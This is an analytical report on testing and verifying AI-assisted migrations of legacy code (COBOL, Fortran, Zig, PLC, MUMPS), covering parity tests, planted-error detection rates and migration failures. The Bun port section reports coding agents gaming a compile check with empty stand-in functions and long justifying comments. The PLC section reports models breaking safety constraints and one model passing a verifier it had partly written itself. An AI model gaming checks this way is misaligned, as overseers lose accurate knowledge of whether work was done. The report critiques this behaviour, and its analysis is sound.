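Researchers at American Express test whole programs from start to finish with a method called the Locksmith Loop, described in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). A rule-based translator converts the COBOL to Java without using a language model. Both versions then run on ordinary computers, with mocks in place of databases and other outside systems.

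Six search algorithms vary the input records and the values the mocks return to reach new branches. One of them tries every pair of values, because a COBOL branch often depends on two fields at once, such as a record type and a status code. All six stalled after covering nearly the same number of branches, within two or three of one another, so the researchers concluded that the program's structure was blocking the remaining branches.

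An AI agent then looks for a way past each block. It might force a database reply to a certain value or make the program call a blocked paragraph directly. It makes the same change to the COBOL and the Java. The change stays only if it opens new branches and both versions still enter the same paragraphs, perform the same outside operations and produce the same final values. The search then resumes from the newly opened code.

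| Program | Lines | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C (public) | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| CBSTM03A (public) | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal, similar to production code | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

The paper's abstract describes coverage of both public programs as nearly complete. On the 924-line program, the tests did enter 24 of 25 paragraphs, but they missed a quarter of the branches. On the internal program, the search alone entered 110 of 142 paragraphs, and the agent's changes raised this to 135.

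The Java matched the COBOL on all 166 tests of the internal program, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the loop repaired the translator after a mismatch and accepted only tests on which the two versions agreed. Forcing a paragraph to run can also produce combinations of values that never occur in real work. The matching results matter less than whether the tests would catch a mistake that nobody had already found and repaired.

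### Planting errors to test the tests

*Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from American Express, used a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. The agents worked backward from an unreached branch to find inputs at the start of the program that would reach it. A test counted only if it was repeatable on the COBOL program from a fresh start. The 849 tests reached 78.1% of the branches. The first 50 reached 47.8%, while the last 449 added about 10 percentage points. The tests exposed 61 lasting defects in the Java, and the researchers also had to make eight lasting repairs to the test equipment.

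Once the Java code passed all 849 tests, the researchers planted 450 errors in it, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. The table covers the 379 errors in code that the tests reached.

| Planted error | Reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file write | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 (93%) |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 (68%) |
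| Changed comparison | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| Shifted REDEFINES layout | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Table position off by one | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 (29%) |
| Wrong sign in packed decimal | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 (0%) |

This is a rare direct measurement of detectability in a COBOL migration. The tests were excellent at catching missing steps but useless for catching rounding errors. The rates for individual error types are more informative than the overall detection rate of 47.6%, because the researchers planted equal numbers of each type, and a real agent may misplace a rounding rule far more often than it deletes a file write. The overall rate is also somewhat too low, because six of the 32 undetected errors that the researchers examined made no difference to what the program did. The other 26 would have shown up only with input values that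 none of the relevant tests contained.

The tests missed the rounding errors because their inputs were chosen to reach branches and rarely included values at which rounding matters. Real records would probably have done much better. Truncating and rounding to the nearest cent give different interest on about half of all balances, so ten ordinary accounts would have a 99.9% chance of exposing a switch between them. An organization needs both kinds of test, because generated tests are good at reaching rare code while real records are good at exposing wrong arithmetic in common code. Even together, they may miss an arithmetic error in rare code.

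The comparison may also have missed some errors because it left out the contents of 36,362 file writes and the details of requests in 44,993 outside calls. It also did not include runs in which the COBOL ended with an error, although a migrated program has to fail correctly too.

### Mistral's Fortran migration

Scientific programs are harder to compare because a correct new version may give results that differ in the last digits. In September 2026, the French AI company Mistral reported on a migration of 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates an underground reservoir. According to Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, it had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

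Mistral built the parity harness before letting agents migrate any code. Agents added lines to the Fortran code that saved the program's state at chosen points, and a test framework loaded those snapshots into the C++ version. The operator's reservoir engineers chose the most important intermediate points. Checking the results at these points as well as the final results helps locate a fault and can reveal two errors that cancel each other out by the end of a run.

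Mistral defined agreement as the outputs being numerically equal. In its example, the C++ code has to reproduce a saved gas density of 42.71834. Matching all seven digits allows a relative difference of about one part in eight million, which is close to the limit of single precision. That is reasonable for one short calculation from a snapshot, but a long simulation may need a looser tolerance.

Another project shows why a tolerance isn't enough to judge every difference. Aktagon's *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) describes moving a Fortran weather model to graphics processors. The errors in air pressure were 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, both under the project's limit of 10⁻⁴. But in one place the old version calculated a temperature of 233.16002 K and the new one 233.16000 K. The program applies a heat correction at 233.16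 K or below, so only the new version applied it. A test could detect this difference, but deciding whether it was harmless required knowledge of the physics. The model's developers reviewed it along with four similar cases and accepted them all as normal numerical variation.

Mistral needed three attempts to find the right role for people. At first, each agent translated one Fortran routine on its own, over a week. The result worked, but it was essentially Fortran in C++ syntax, with the old COMMON blocks turned into global structures and the GO TO jumps still in place. Parity tests don't measure whether anyone can maintain the new code. Mistral then organized agents into planners, coders, testers and reviewers. The code improved, but the agents stalled on bugs after trying a few repairs. In the third arrangement, a person ran the coder, tester and reviewer agents module by module and stepped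 in when they got stuck. Sfiligoi (2026) also found AI tools inadequate by themselves when moving a 60,000-line physics program from Fortran to C++.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Tests check selected inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input in a stated range. One way to get such a proof is to turn both programs into formulas and use a solver to search for any input on which they differ. If none exists, the programs are equivalent, provided the formulas describe them correctly.

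*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a tax program. The COBOL charges 24% on incomes up to and including $191,950, and 32% on incomes above that. A Python version has `<` where the COBOL has `<=`. Tests with incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 pass, and so would tests that reached every branch without hitting an exact boundary. The solver finds the income of exactly $191,950, for which the COBOL calculates a tax of $46,068 and the Python $61,424.

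Blain's tool translates COBOL to Python by fixed rules and then tries to prove that the two match. It proved 606 of 2,345 programs equivalent. But 540 of those take no input, so running each version once would have been just as informative. Only 14 proofs covered a range of inputs that affected the result. Most of the remaining programs depended on features the tool can't express as formulas, including loops, files and database queries. On two public business applications, it could model just one of 712 paragraphs.

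A proof can also be sound and still be wrong about the real program. In August 2026, Blain ran 49 programs, all written by other people, that an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent, and compared the results with GnuCOBOL's. They disagreed in 24 cases, mainly because the formulas allowed numbers of unlimited length, while COBOL cuts each number to fit its field. The solver had proved only that the Python matched a simplified description of the COBOL. Blain has since changed the tool but has not repeated the check.

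AI agents have become very good at writing proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert and a team of agents took about six weeks to move the core of CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, into the proof language Lean. They completed all 4,908 proof obligations. However, they started with CompCert's exact mathematical definition of C and its complete set of proofs. To do the same for a bank's COBOL, someone would have to define IBM's dialect, the compiler settings, CICS and the database just as exactly. Writing those definitions now looks like a bigger obstacle than finding the proofs.

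Smaller targets for proof are more realistic. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a system that proves that a compiler's changes to code are correct, for code without loops and for a limited class of loops. *ForTress* (2026) extracts reusable rules from a model's Fortran-to-Python translations and checks some of them with proofs in Lean. Proving a rule is worthwhile because a migration may apply it thousands of times. A bank could start with the rule for rounding, where the American Express tests caught nothing.

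### Parallel runs

In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same live work and engineers compare the results. Mechanical Orchard's *Verify, then trust* describes running the new program this way until it meets its requirements, and only then retiring the old one. The New York Times did something similar with test data for the current day. It ran its old and new batch processes side by side, which tested code that depended on the day of the week or month and showed whether the new system could correctly process its own output from the day before.

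The main advantage of a parallel run is volume. If a job processes a million records a night, a branch that runs once in 100,000 records will run about ten times each night. The records are also real, so they include odd combinations that a test designer might not think of.

When the old and new systems both run live, only one can be allowed to send payments, so the engineers have to hold back the other's output, and the code that sends it may go untested. Errors also carry forward, so if the new system gets a balance wrong on Monday, every later balance for that account will differ too. The engineers can copy the old system's data across each night to make new errors easier to see, but they may then miss a small error that matters only when it builds up over weeks.

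Even a long comparison can miss a case that comes up on the first day of real use. Just after the Times switched over, a subscriber complained that the newspaper had not arrived for 147 days. The program stored the number of days in a field that could hold at most 99, and the new Java code stopped with an error. When De Marco and colleagues tried the same complaint on the mainframe, the old program truncated the number, calculated the wrong credit and carried on. Stopping with an error might be an improvement in another setting, but here it caused a critical batch job to fail that the old system would have finished.

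### Why batch jobs are easier to test than online transactions

Batch jobs suit parity testing because they produce the same results every time they run with the same files and date. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) describes how its agent, Devin, used this repeatability to migrate a carmaker's 25,000-line customs workflow. Devin was given the COBOL code's inputs and outputs, so it could test its work without a mainframe. It wrote a Python version, ran it and corrected each mismatch until the results agreed.

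Cognition estimates that batch work makes up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. It believes online transactions cannot yet be migrated autonomously, because there is no isolated copy of the live environment and no clean set of inputs and outputs.

Much of the difficulty comes from the order of events. Suppose an account holds $100, and two people try to withdraw $80 and $50 at almost the same moment. The bank pays whichever request it handles first and refuses the other. Either result is correct, but a parity test would report a mismatch if the old and new systems handled the requests in different orders.

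Testers can record the original order of requests and replay them one at a time. AWS offers a tool that replays recorded mainframe terminal sessions as well as batch jobs, so Cognition's distinction is not absolute. Replaying requests one at a time can show that a withdrawal screen calculates the right balance, but it removes the overlap between requests and so misses faults that depend on timing. Testing every possible overlap is impractical because two transactions of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and three in 756,756.

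AWS limited the first general release of its AI testing features to batch work. For online systems, Cognition expects engineers to move live traffic off the mainframe gradually. This limits how many customers an error can affect, but some customers will still encounter it first.

Batch jobs can have timing faults too. On another day at the Times, the scheduler started two jobs at the same time, and both wrote to the same file and corrupted it. Testing each job separately could not have revealed this fault.

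### When the old output is no guide

In a parity test, whatever the old program does counts as correct, including its bugs. Ferenczi and Docherty's team say so directly, and in a migration this is usually the right choice. The Times system sent out more than 3,500 files and reports a day, and the project team didn't know who received them all. If an old report has always been one cent too low, another program may have been adding the cent back for 20 years, and correcting the report would make that program wrong. It is safer to reproduce the bug and fix it later, once someone has found out who depends on it.

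Engineers can check new year-end routines against the old system's output, but they may have trouble setting up the test. They can set the clock to December 31 on both systems, but the routine also needs accounts with a full year of consistent entries. The best test data is a copy of the files saved at a real year-end, if the organization kept one. Rules for leap years or for a change in tax law may need further tests, because last year's files will not trigger them.

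Privacy rules may prevent the bank from copying customer records to the place where the agent works. Replacing names and account numbers in the records can help, but it can also remove details that would expose a fault. For example, if this masking turns account numbers with letters into plain digits, the test will no longer reveal a difference between EBCDIC and ASCII sorting. American Express used no customer data and generated its inputs from the record layouts in copybooks. Such tests can reach rarely used code, but they aren't a sample of real work, so the 3/*n* limit doesn't apply. The bank could instead run the comparison inside its protected systems and give the agent only a description of each mismatch, without the customer's details.

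Repairs and new features are the hardest changes to test against the old system, because the old output is wrong or doesn't exist. The old program can still show whether a change has affected anything it shouldn't. Suppose a bank adds a fee waiver for customers over 65. Before running the test, the engineers can write down which bills should change. If any other bill changes, or an eligible customer still pays the fee, the new code is wrong.

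Tests for bills that are supposed to change need new expected amounts. AWS advises basing such tests on the new specification. An employee who knows the rule, rather than the agent, should calculate some of the amounts by hand, including the bill of a customer who turns 65 mid-month.

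## What modernization projects have shown

A new system can give the right output for every test record and still fail on its first day of live use. This happened to TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The failure did not involve AI, but it is a useful first example because two regulators investigated it and published what the bank had tested, what it had skipped and what the failure cost.

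### TSB's weekend move

TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which worked in Spain. The British version was unproven. It needed 221 applications, only 69 of which already existed in the Spanish version, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

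The new platform ran in two data centers at once, so that customers would keep their service if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. In the weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal from Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, to test only one. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's IT staff made this decision without documenting it or raising it with senior committees, because they saw no risk in it.

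After the move, configuration errors at the two centers broke customers' sessions in the app and on the website. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the missing test would probably have found the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority said only that TSB lost a chance to find some of the errors.

Customers who couldn't log in overloaded the bank's phone lines. Others went to branches, where failing systems caused long queues. The problems affected all 550 branches, and TSB did not return to normal service until December 10, more than seven months later. In the first year it received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the fines would have totalled £69.5 million if TSB had not settled. In a separate *Final Notice*,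 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620.

The customer data moved successfully, so a comparison of old and new account balances would probably have shown no errors. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. An agent that translated every program perfectly would have prevented only the coding faults.

Lack of time made the testing worse. TSB chose its original target date before it had finished listing what the new system had to do. When the work fell behind, types of testing that should have run in sequence ran at the same time, and the last tests ended the day before the board met to approve the move. Agents that write code faster would help a project like this only if its managers spent the saved time on testing.

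TSB also relied on a letter in which SABIS expressed confidence that the platform was ready. Both regulators found that parts of the letter, and of the suppliers' confirmations behind it, described intentions or expectations rather than completed work. A bank takes much the same risk if it accepts a coding agent's report of success without checking it.

The errors cost TSB so much partly because returning to Lloyds's platform was practically impossible once the data had moved. The bank had to repair the new system while customers were using it. Its crisis rehearsals had assumed that staff would fix any incident within a few days.

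### Anthropic's COBOL post and IBM's reply

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI*, a short article published on February 23, 2026, alarmed IBM's investors. It argued that modernization had stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. It said Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could now do much of that work, and teams could finish "in quarters instead of years".

IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day to close at $223.35, their worst day since October 2000 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*, 2026). *IBM gets the Anthropic treatment* (Oreskovic, 2026) presented the fall as the latest in a series of such shocks from AI companies. The shares had now lost 27% in February, possibly their steepest monthly fall since 1968, according to *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026). Those two percentages imply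 that the shares had lost about 16% that month before the post appeared, so COBOL was not investors' only worry.

The post contained very little evidence to justify such a large reaction. It included no named customers or measured results, and it repeated the old claim that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions. Its advice was more careful than its headline. In the approach it describes, the agent maps the code and suggests an order of work, and the organization's engineers decide what to move first. They then replace one component at a time, running the old and new code side by side.

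The agent also drafts tests that check whether the new code gives the same output as the COBOL, and the engineers decide whether those tests are sufficient. This works well only if the tests run the COBOL, and the post does not explain how a team without a spare mainframe should do that.

IBM replied the same day. Thomas, who distinguishes translating code from modernizing a platform, listed what a COBOL program on an IBM mainframe depends on, including its database, security system and message queues. The TSB case supports this argument, since the bank's troubles came largely from its platform. But Thomas also estimated that about 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe, where IBM's objection is much weaker.

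IBM and Anthropic are less opposed than the exchange suggests. IBM's own modernization tool, Project Bob, can use several AI models, including Claude, according to *IBM vs. Anthropic* (Ashley, 2026).

### Results from banks and agencies

Thomas gave three examples of customers who had benefited from IBM's tools. Royal Bank of Canada used an AI assistant to map the structure and data flows of its core programs. The National Organization for Social Insurance used the same assistant to look for unnecessary COBOL, and cut the search time from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. ANZ Bank reduced manual operations by 60%, though Thomas credited this to modern development tools in general and did not mention AI.

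None of these examples is a migration, and none includes an error rate. The social insurance result shows why an error rate matters. Finding superfluous code 16 times as fast is valuable if the code really is superfluous, but if 5% of it runs once a year, at a benefit adjustment, the agency could delete code it needs.

Microsoft was more open about its difficulties in its July 2025 account of the migration tool it built with Bankdata, a Danish company whose member banks hold over 30% of the country's banking market. Bankdata still runs more than 70 million lines of code on a mainframe. It thinks most of these systems should stay there and wants to move only some.

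In late 2024, the engineers first tried chat sessions with GPT-4, which produced a mixture of guesswork and what they called "hallucinational gibberish". They soon found that public COBOL examples did not resemble real systems, so Bankdata gave them one small module. The two companies then spent two days testing the agents on longer chains of programs that call one another. The agents could follow these chains only to the third level. When the engineers supplied too much code at once, the agents lost track of it and either invented things or stopped writing.

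The names and comments in Bankdata's code were in Danish, so the engineers recommend translating them before an agent reads the code. The tool also cleans the text to avoid triggering Microsoft's filter for offensive content, since the Danish word for "end" is an insult in English. This cleaning carries a small risk, because changing a field name in one program but not in another could break the link between them.

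Microsoft's engineers concluded that tests were crucial for checking the agents' output. The workflow they published analyzes the COBOL, maps its dependencies, writes the Java and produces a report, but has no step that runs both programs and compares the results. Microsoft did not publish detailed results because Bankdata's code is sensitive. The article describes an experiment on a small part of a bank's software and does not show that any Danish bank was running AI-written Java in place of its COBOL. Newer models would probably do better than the ones used in the experiment.

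LG CNS, a South Korean IT services company, has gone much further. In a customer story, Anthropic reports that the company used Claude to convert 2,888 of the 2,913 interfaces (99.1%) in a 20-year-old system, along with 1,340 screens. The work took seven months and cost about half as much as a conventional rebuild. This large, finished project is good evidence that agents can save time and money. But the 99.1% is a completion rate, so it would include a converted interface that rounds amounts incorrectly.

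Sellers wrote all of these accounts, as well as those of Mistral's Fortran migration and Cognition's customs project. The accounts could be accurate and still mislead, because sellers choose which customers to write about and mostly report time and cost. Organizations that run the software have disclosed more about errors. American Express published the share of planted faults that its tests missed, and the team that moved the New York Times's delivery system described the jobs that crashed after the switch. Regulators disclosed even more in the TSB case, where they could examine board papers and test reports that banks would not normally release.

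### The Bun port

The best-documented large migration by AI agents moved Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Bun is not a legacy system. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a fairly new language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes of that kind.

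In May 2026, Sumner had Claude port all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this too is partly a seller's account. Willison (2026), an outsider, checked part of it by inspecting an installed copy of Claude Code, and found signs that it contained the unreleased Rust version of Bun, as Sumner had said.

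Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others looked for faults. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

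When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours. An organization that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted the stand-ins.

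The code did not work at all when the agents first finished writing it. Getting it to work depended on Bun's test suite, which on Linux has about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. In the first two days of full testing, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

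The suite had other advantages besides its size. It was written in TypeScript and tests Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust version. The expected answers also existed before the port began, so an agent that misread the Zig could not build its mistake into them, as it could with tests it wrote itself. And because the tests ran on ordinary computers, the agents could try a repair and check the result hundreds of times.

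Few COBOL systems have these advantages. Any tests they have may depend on one mainframe and its data, and many of the expected results are known only from the old program's behavior. Sumner had also written the original Bun, so he could judge whether a translation kept its meaning, but the person who could do that for a bank's system may have retired 20 years ago.

### What a million checks missed

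Even with these tests, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner's team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is also how a model gets COBOL's rounding wrong in Java. The table gives Sumner's four examples.

| Difference in the Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|
| Release builds skipped work written inside a debugging check | Live updating of some web pages broke |
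| A routine refused text with an odd number of bytes | Bun crashed instead of ignoring the last byte |
| A placeholder value of 64 stayed in the code | Bun could store 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and large projects crashed |
| The program read color codes after inserting text instead of before | A stray letter appeared after package names |

The first of these is easy to miss in a review. In simplified form, the two versions were:

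```text
Zig:    assert(add_file(f) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)
```

Both lines appear to add a file and check the result. The Zig program always adds the file, but the Rust compiler removes the whole line from the version users receive, so the file never gets added. The fault did not occur in the version developers use for debugging. TSB had a similar problem on a much larger scale because its tests ran on one data center while its customers used two.

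Users could also notice and report all four faults fairly easily, because Bun crashed, printed an error or showed a wrong letter. The count of 19 is therefore probably close to the true number of faults that people notice, but there could be others that nobody has noticed. A COBOL program's Java replacement could have a less noticeable fault, such as paying $0.20 in interest instead of $0.19. Nothing would crash, and few customers would complain about an extra cent.

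Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one for every 28,000 lines. At the same rate, Bankdata's 70 million lines of mainframe code would produce about 2,500 regressions. This estimate is rough because the languages and the work are so different. An organization with weaker tests than Bun's should probably expect a higher rate.

Bun could also tolerate errors that a bank could not. Sumner merged the code before releasing it as a numbered version, so users who had trouble could stay with the last Zig version. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one and uses far less memory in long-running jobs.

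### Building tests where none exist

In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) says that most projects will not have a test suite like Bun's and explains how to make up for it. A team first needs a "judge", a set of tests that can run on both the old program and the new one. The team keeps the existing tests that check the program from the outside and rewrites them so that they don't depend on the old language. It then runs them on the original code, where they should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where they should fail.

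The second check matters more, but teams could easily skip it. Without it, the American Express tests would have seemed adequate, even though they missed every planted rounding error.

Anthropic's example of a project without a ready-made test suite is a port by Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's team for experimental products. Over a weekend, Krieger's agents moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. To check the port, a script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. After all seven passed, Claude wrote its own end-to-end tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what broke. These runs caught minor faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

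The guide treats the original program as the source of correct answers, and advises teams without tests to have Claude write some. That is sound advice for an internal tool that runs on a laptop, but a bank first has to give the agent a runnable copy of the old system, with realistic data and working substitutes for everything the system connects to. Building that copy may take longer than the translation.

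Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* is for organizations that commission such work, and is more cautious than the February post. It says agents can finish a modernization in months, but "change management still sets the pace". Its six steps are meant to settle the target, the certificate (the evidence for accepting the new code) and the promotion policy (the rules for moving it into live use).

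For an overnight interest job, the certificate might require results that match to the cent on a month of real files and on a saved year-end, and proof that the tests catch a planted rounding error. The promotion policy might start with 1% of accounts, name the person who can stop the move, and keep the old job ready to resume. TSB had many formal approvals, including a 972-page memo for its board, but a separate memo on the test results included no explicit statement that TSB had never tested both data centers together. A useful certificate would list the tests a team dropped as well as those it passed.

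### Why a lack of reported failures means little

Of the AI projects described here, only Bun has a list of the errors that got past the tests. The others may also have had such errors. Bun's code and bug reports are public, so its users would have exposed the errors anyway. A bank that finds a fault in the interest calculation in its private code has a strong incentive to correct the accounts quietly, unless the law requires it to disclose the fault.

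When operators rarely disclose errors, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a migration caused none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a migration has caused a serious error, and that operators make 5% of such errors public. If no error is reported, the chance that there is one falls only to 48.7%. If operators published 80% of such errors, it would fall to 16.7%. The disclosure rate is even lower for silent errors, because operators have to discover them before they can publish them.

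Even when a failure becomes public, it can be hard to tell whether AI was responsible. A customer who sees a wrong balance cannot know whether an agent, a programmer or a bad configuration caused it, and the bank may not know either if it kept no record of which code the agent wrote.

Official investigations can answer such questions, but they are slow. TSB's failure was obvious to millions of people on the first day, but regulators took four years and eight months to publish their findings.

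## Which systems combine weak checks with high stakes

Operators disclose few failures, so nobody can rank legacy systems by the harm agents have caused. A rough ranking of where to expect harm has to start from which errors agents make, which of those errors the checks miss, and how much harm the missed errors cause.

### A simple risk model

Multiplying the expected number of faulty changes that reach live use by their average cost, *C*, gives

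expected harm = *N* × *p* × *m* × *C*.

As before, *N* is the number of changes and *p* is the share of them that contain an error. The share of errors that get past every check, *m*, is 1 minus their detectability.

Two invented cases, a bank's new payment app and a tax agency's old assembly program, show how weak checks can outweigh a low error rate. In the app, 5% of the agents' changes contain an error. Tests catch 90% of the errors and reviewers catch 60%, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, and 0.2% of all changes carry an undetected error. In the tax program, only 2% of changes contain an error, but tests catch 30% and reviewers 20%. Together they miss 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and 1.12% of all changes carry an undetected error. The rate of undetected errors is more than five times as high in the tax program, although the agents make errors there less than half as often.

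A manager can also use the model to decide what to pay for. An agent that made half as many errors would cut the tax program's undetected errors from 1.12% to 0.56% of changes. A new parity test that caught 80% of the errors the other checks missed would cut them to about 0.22%, almost as low as the app's rate.

### When checks fail together

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error the tests miss is no more likely than any other to get past the reviewers. But the test writer and the code reviewer may both have relied on the same wrong description of the program. AI reviewers can share blind spots too.

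If two checks miss fractions *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, the fraction that both miss is at most the smaller of the two and at least *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For the payment app, anywhere from 0% to 0.5% of changes could therefore carry an undetected error, compared with 0.2% if the checks are independent. For the tax program, the range is 1.0% to 1.4%. Compared with independent checks, shared blind spots can multiply the app's risk by up to 2.5 and the tax program's by up to 1.25. They matter most where the checks look strongest, because two weak checks miss mostly the same errors even when they are independent.

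Averages can also mislead. Suppose 90% of a system's errors cost $1,000 each and the checks miss 10% of them, while the other 10% cost $1 million each and the checks miss 60%. The average miss rate is 15% and the average cost is $100,900, so the formula gives an expected harm of about $15,000 per error. The true figure is about $60,000, because the checks miss expensive errors more often. Old financial systems probably have this problem, since a silent error in an interest rule can affect every account.

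How much harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. A bank that miscalculates interest can correct the figure and refund its customers, but a hospital can't take back a drug a patient has already received.

### Controllers in factories and utilities

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that operates machinery such as pumps, valves and conveyors. It reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs in a cycle called a scan, which it often repeats many times a second. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines its languages, including Structured Text, which looks like Pascal, and ladder diagrams, which look like electrical wiring.

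Companies keep most of this code private. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a field with few datasets, little sharing and poor access to private industrial data. The best public measurement is in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026). Chen, Hu and colleagues gathered Structured Text from GitHub and earlier research and turned 301 programs into a benchmark. About half of the tasks came from three repositories.

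Eight models each wrote a program for every task, and the benchmark compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. On average, 84.9% of the programs compiled and 74.6% passed. GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.7% of its programs compiling and 84.4% passing, so compilation caught only about a fifth of its failures. Across all eight models, the pass rate fell from 87% when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80, and programs that control whole plants are much longer than 80 lines.

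One of the failures, by GPT-4o, involved a shift register, which moves a row of values along by one place. A conveyor might use a shift register to track which positions hold a part.

```text
Correct:        GPT-4o's version:
Q3 := Q2;       Q0 := D0;
Q2 := Q1;       Q1 := Q0;
Q1 := Q0;       Q2 := Q1;
Q0 := D0;       Q3 := Q2;
```

GPT-4o's version overwrites each value before copying it, so the new value fills the whole row. When the row held 1111 and the next input was 0, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. On a conveyor, the controller would have lost track of three parts. Two scans later, a reset cleared the row in both versions, and their outputs matched again.

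Chen and colleagues used such cases to measure how much a weaker check would miss. Five of the models had produced 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them (62%). Comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34 (22%), though the share ranged from 12% to 28% depending on where the sampling started. Few other studies of rare languages report a miss rate this directly.

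An organization with a working controller could make the same comparison by recording the controller's sensor readings and replaying them to the new program. But the recorded readings don't change in response to what the new program does. If it opens a valve later than the old program did, the pressure readings that follow should change, but the replayed ones stay the same.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the part. Every command came in the right order, so a check of the commands alone could not detect the failure.

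The benchmark has 100 tasks, each under several operating conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both easy cases, where the program performs one basic function, and medium cases, where several functions of a single job depend on each other. It succeeded in 24.5% of hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment. It broke a safety constraint in 65% of its runs on the hard motion-control tasks, for example by moving a device when movement was prohibited.

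A basic check of each program's format and its connections to the plant accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's cases. Of those, 37% failed the task or broke a safety constraint. Four workflows that gave GPT-5.5 tools such as compiler feedback and formal verification brought no consistent improvement. In one workflow, the model wrote both the program and the properties that a verifier checked it against. Both required confirmation that a receiver had the part before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper had let go, so the program passed verification but waited forever.

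These results are serious but not conclusive. In the main comparison, the models could not use tools or revise their programs, and newer models would probably do better. Kim and colleagues also haven't compared their simulated plant with real equipment. Engineers normally test a new program on the machine before production starts, which should expose a lift that leaves parts behind. They are less likely to see a conflict that occurs only when two jobs need the same shuttle at once.

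### MUMPS in hospitals

MUMPS has far more public code than its reputation suggests, but nearly all of it comes from one family of systems. According to Diggs and colleagues, the open version of VistA, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' health record system, has more than 36,000 files and nearly 400,000 subroutines. In April 2026, Barton announced a two-terabyte archive of code and documents from VistA and a related Indian Health Service system (*VistA & RPMS archive + AI-friendly search index*). Coding agents can search the archive as they work. An agent may therefore do well on VistA and much worse on a commercial hospital system, whose code is private and follows other conventions.

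MUMPS itself offers little protection. It is typeless, as LIMSWiki's *MUMPS* notes, so a variable can hold text and later a number. When a program does arithmetic on text, MUMPS uses the digits at the start and ignores the rest. It also evaluates expressions strictly from left to right, without doing multiplication first.

```text
SET DOSE="1,000 mg"
WRITE DOSE*2               ; prints 2
WRITE 10+5*3               ; prints 45
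```

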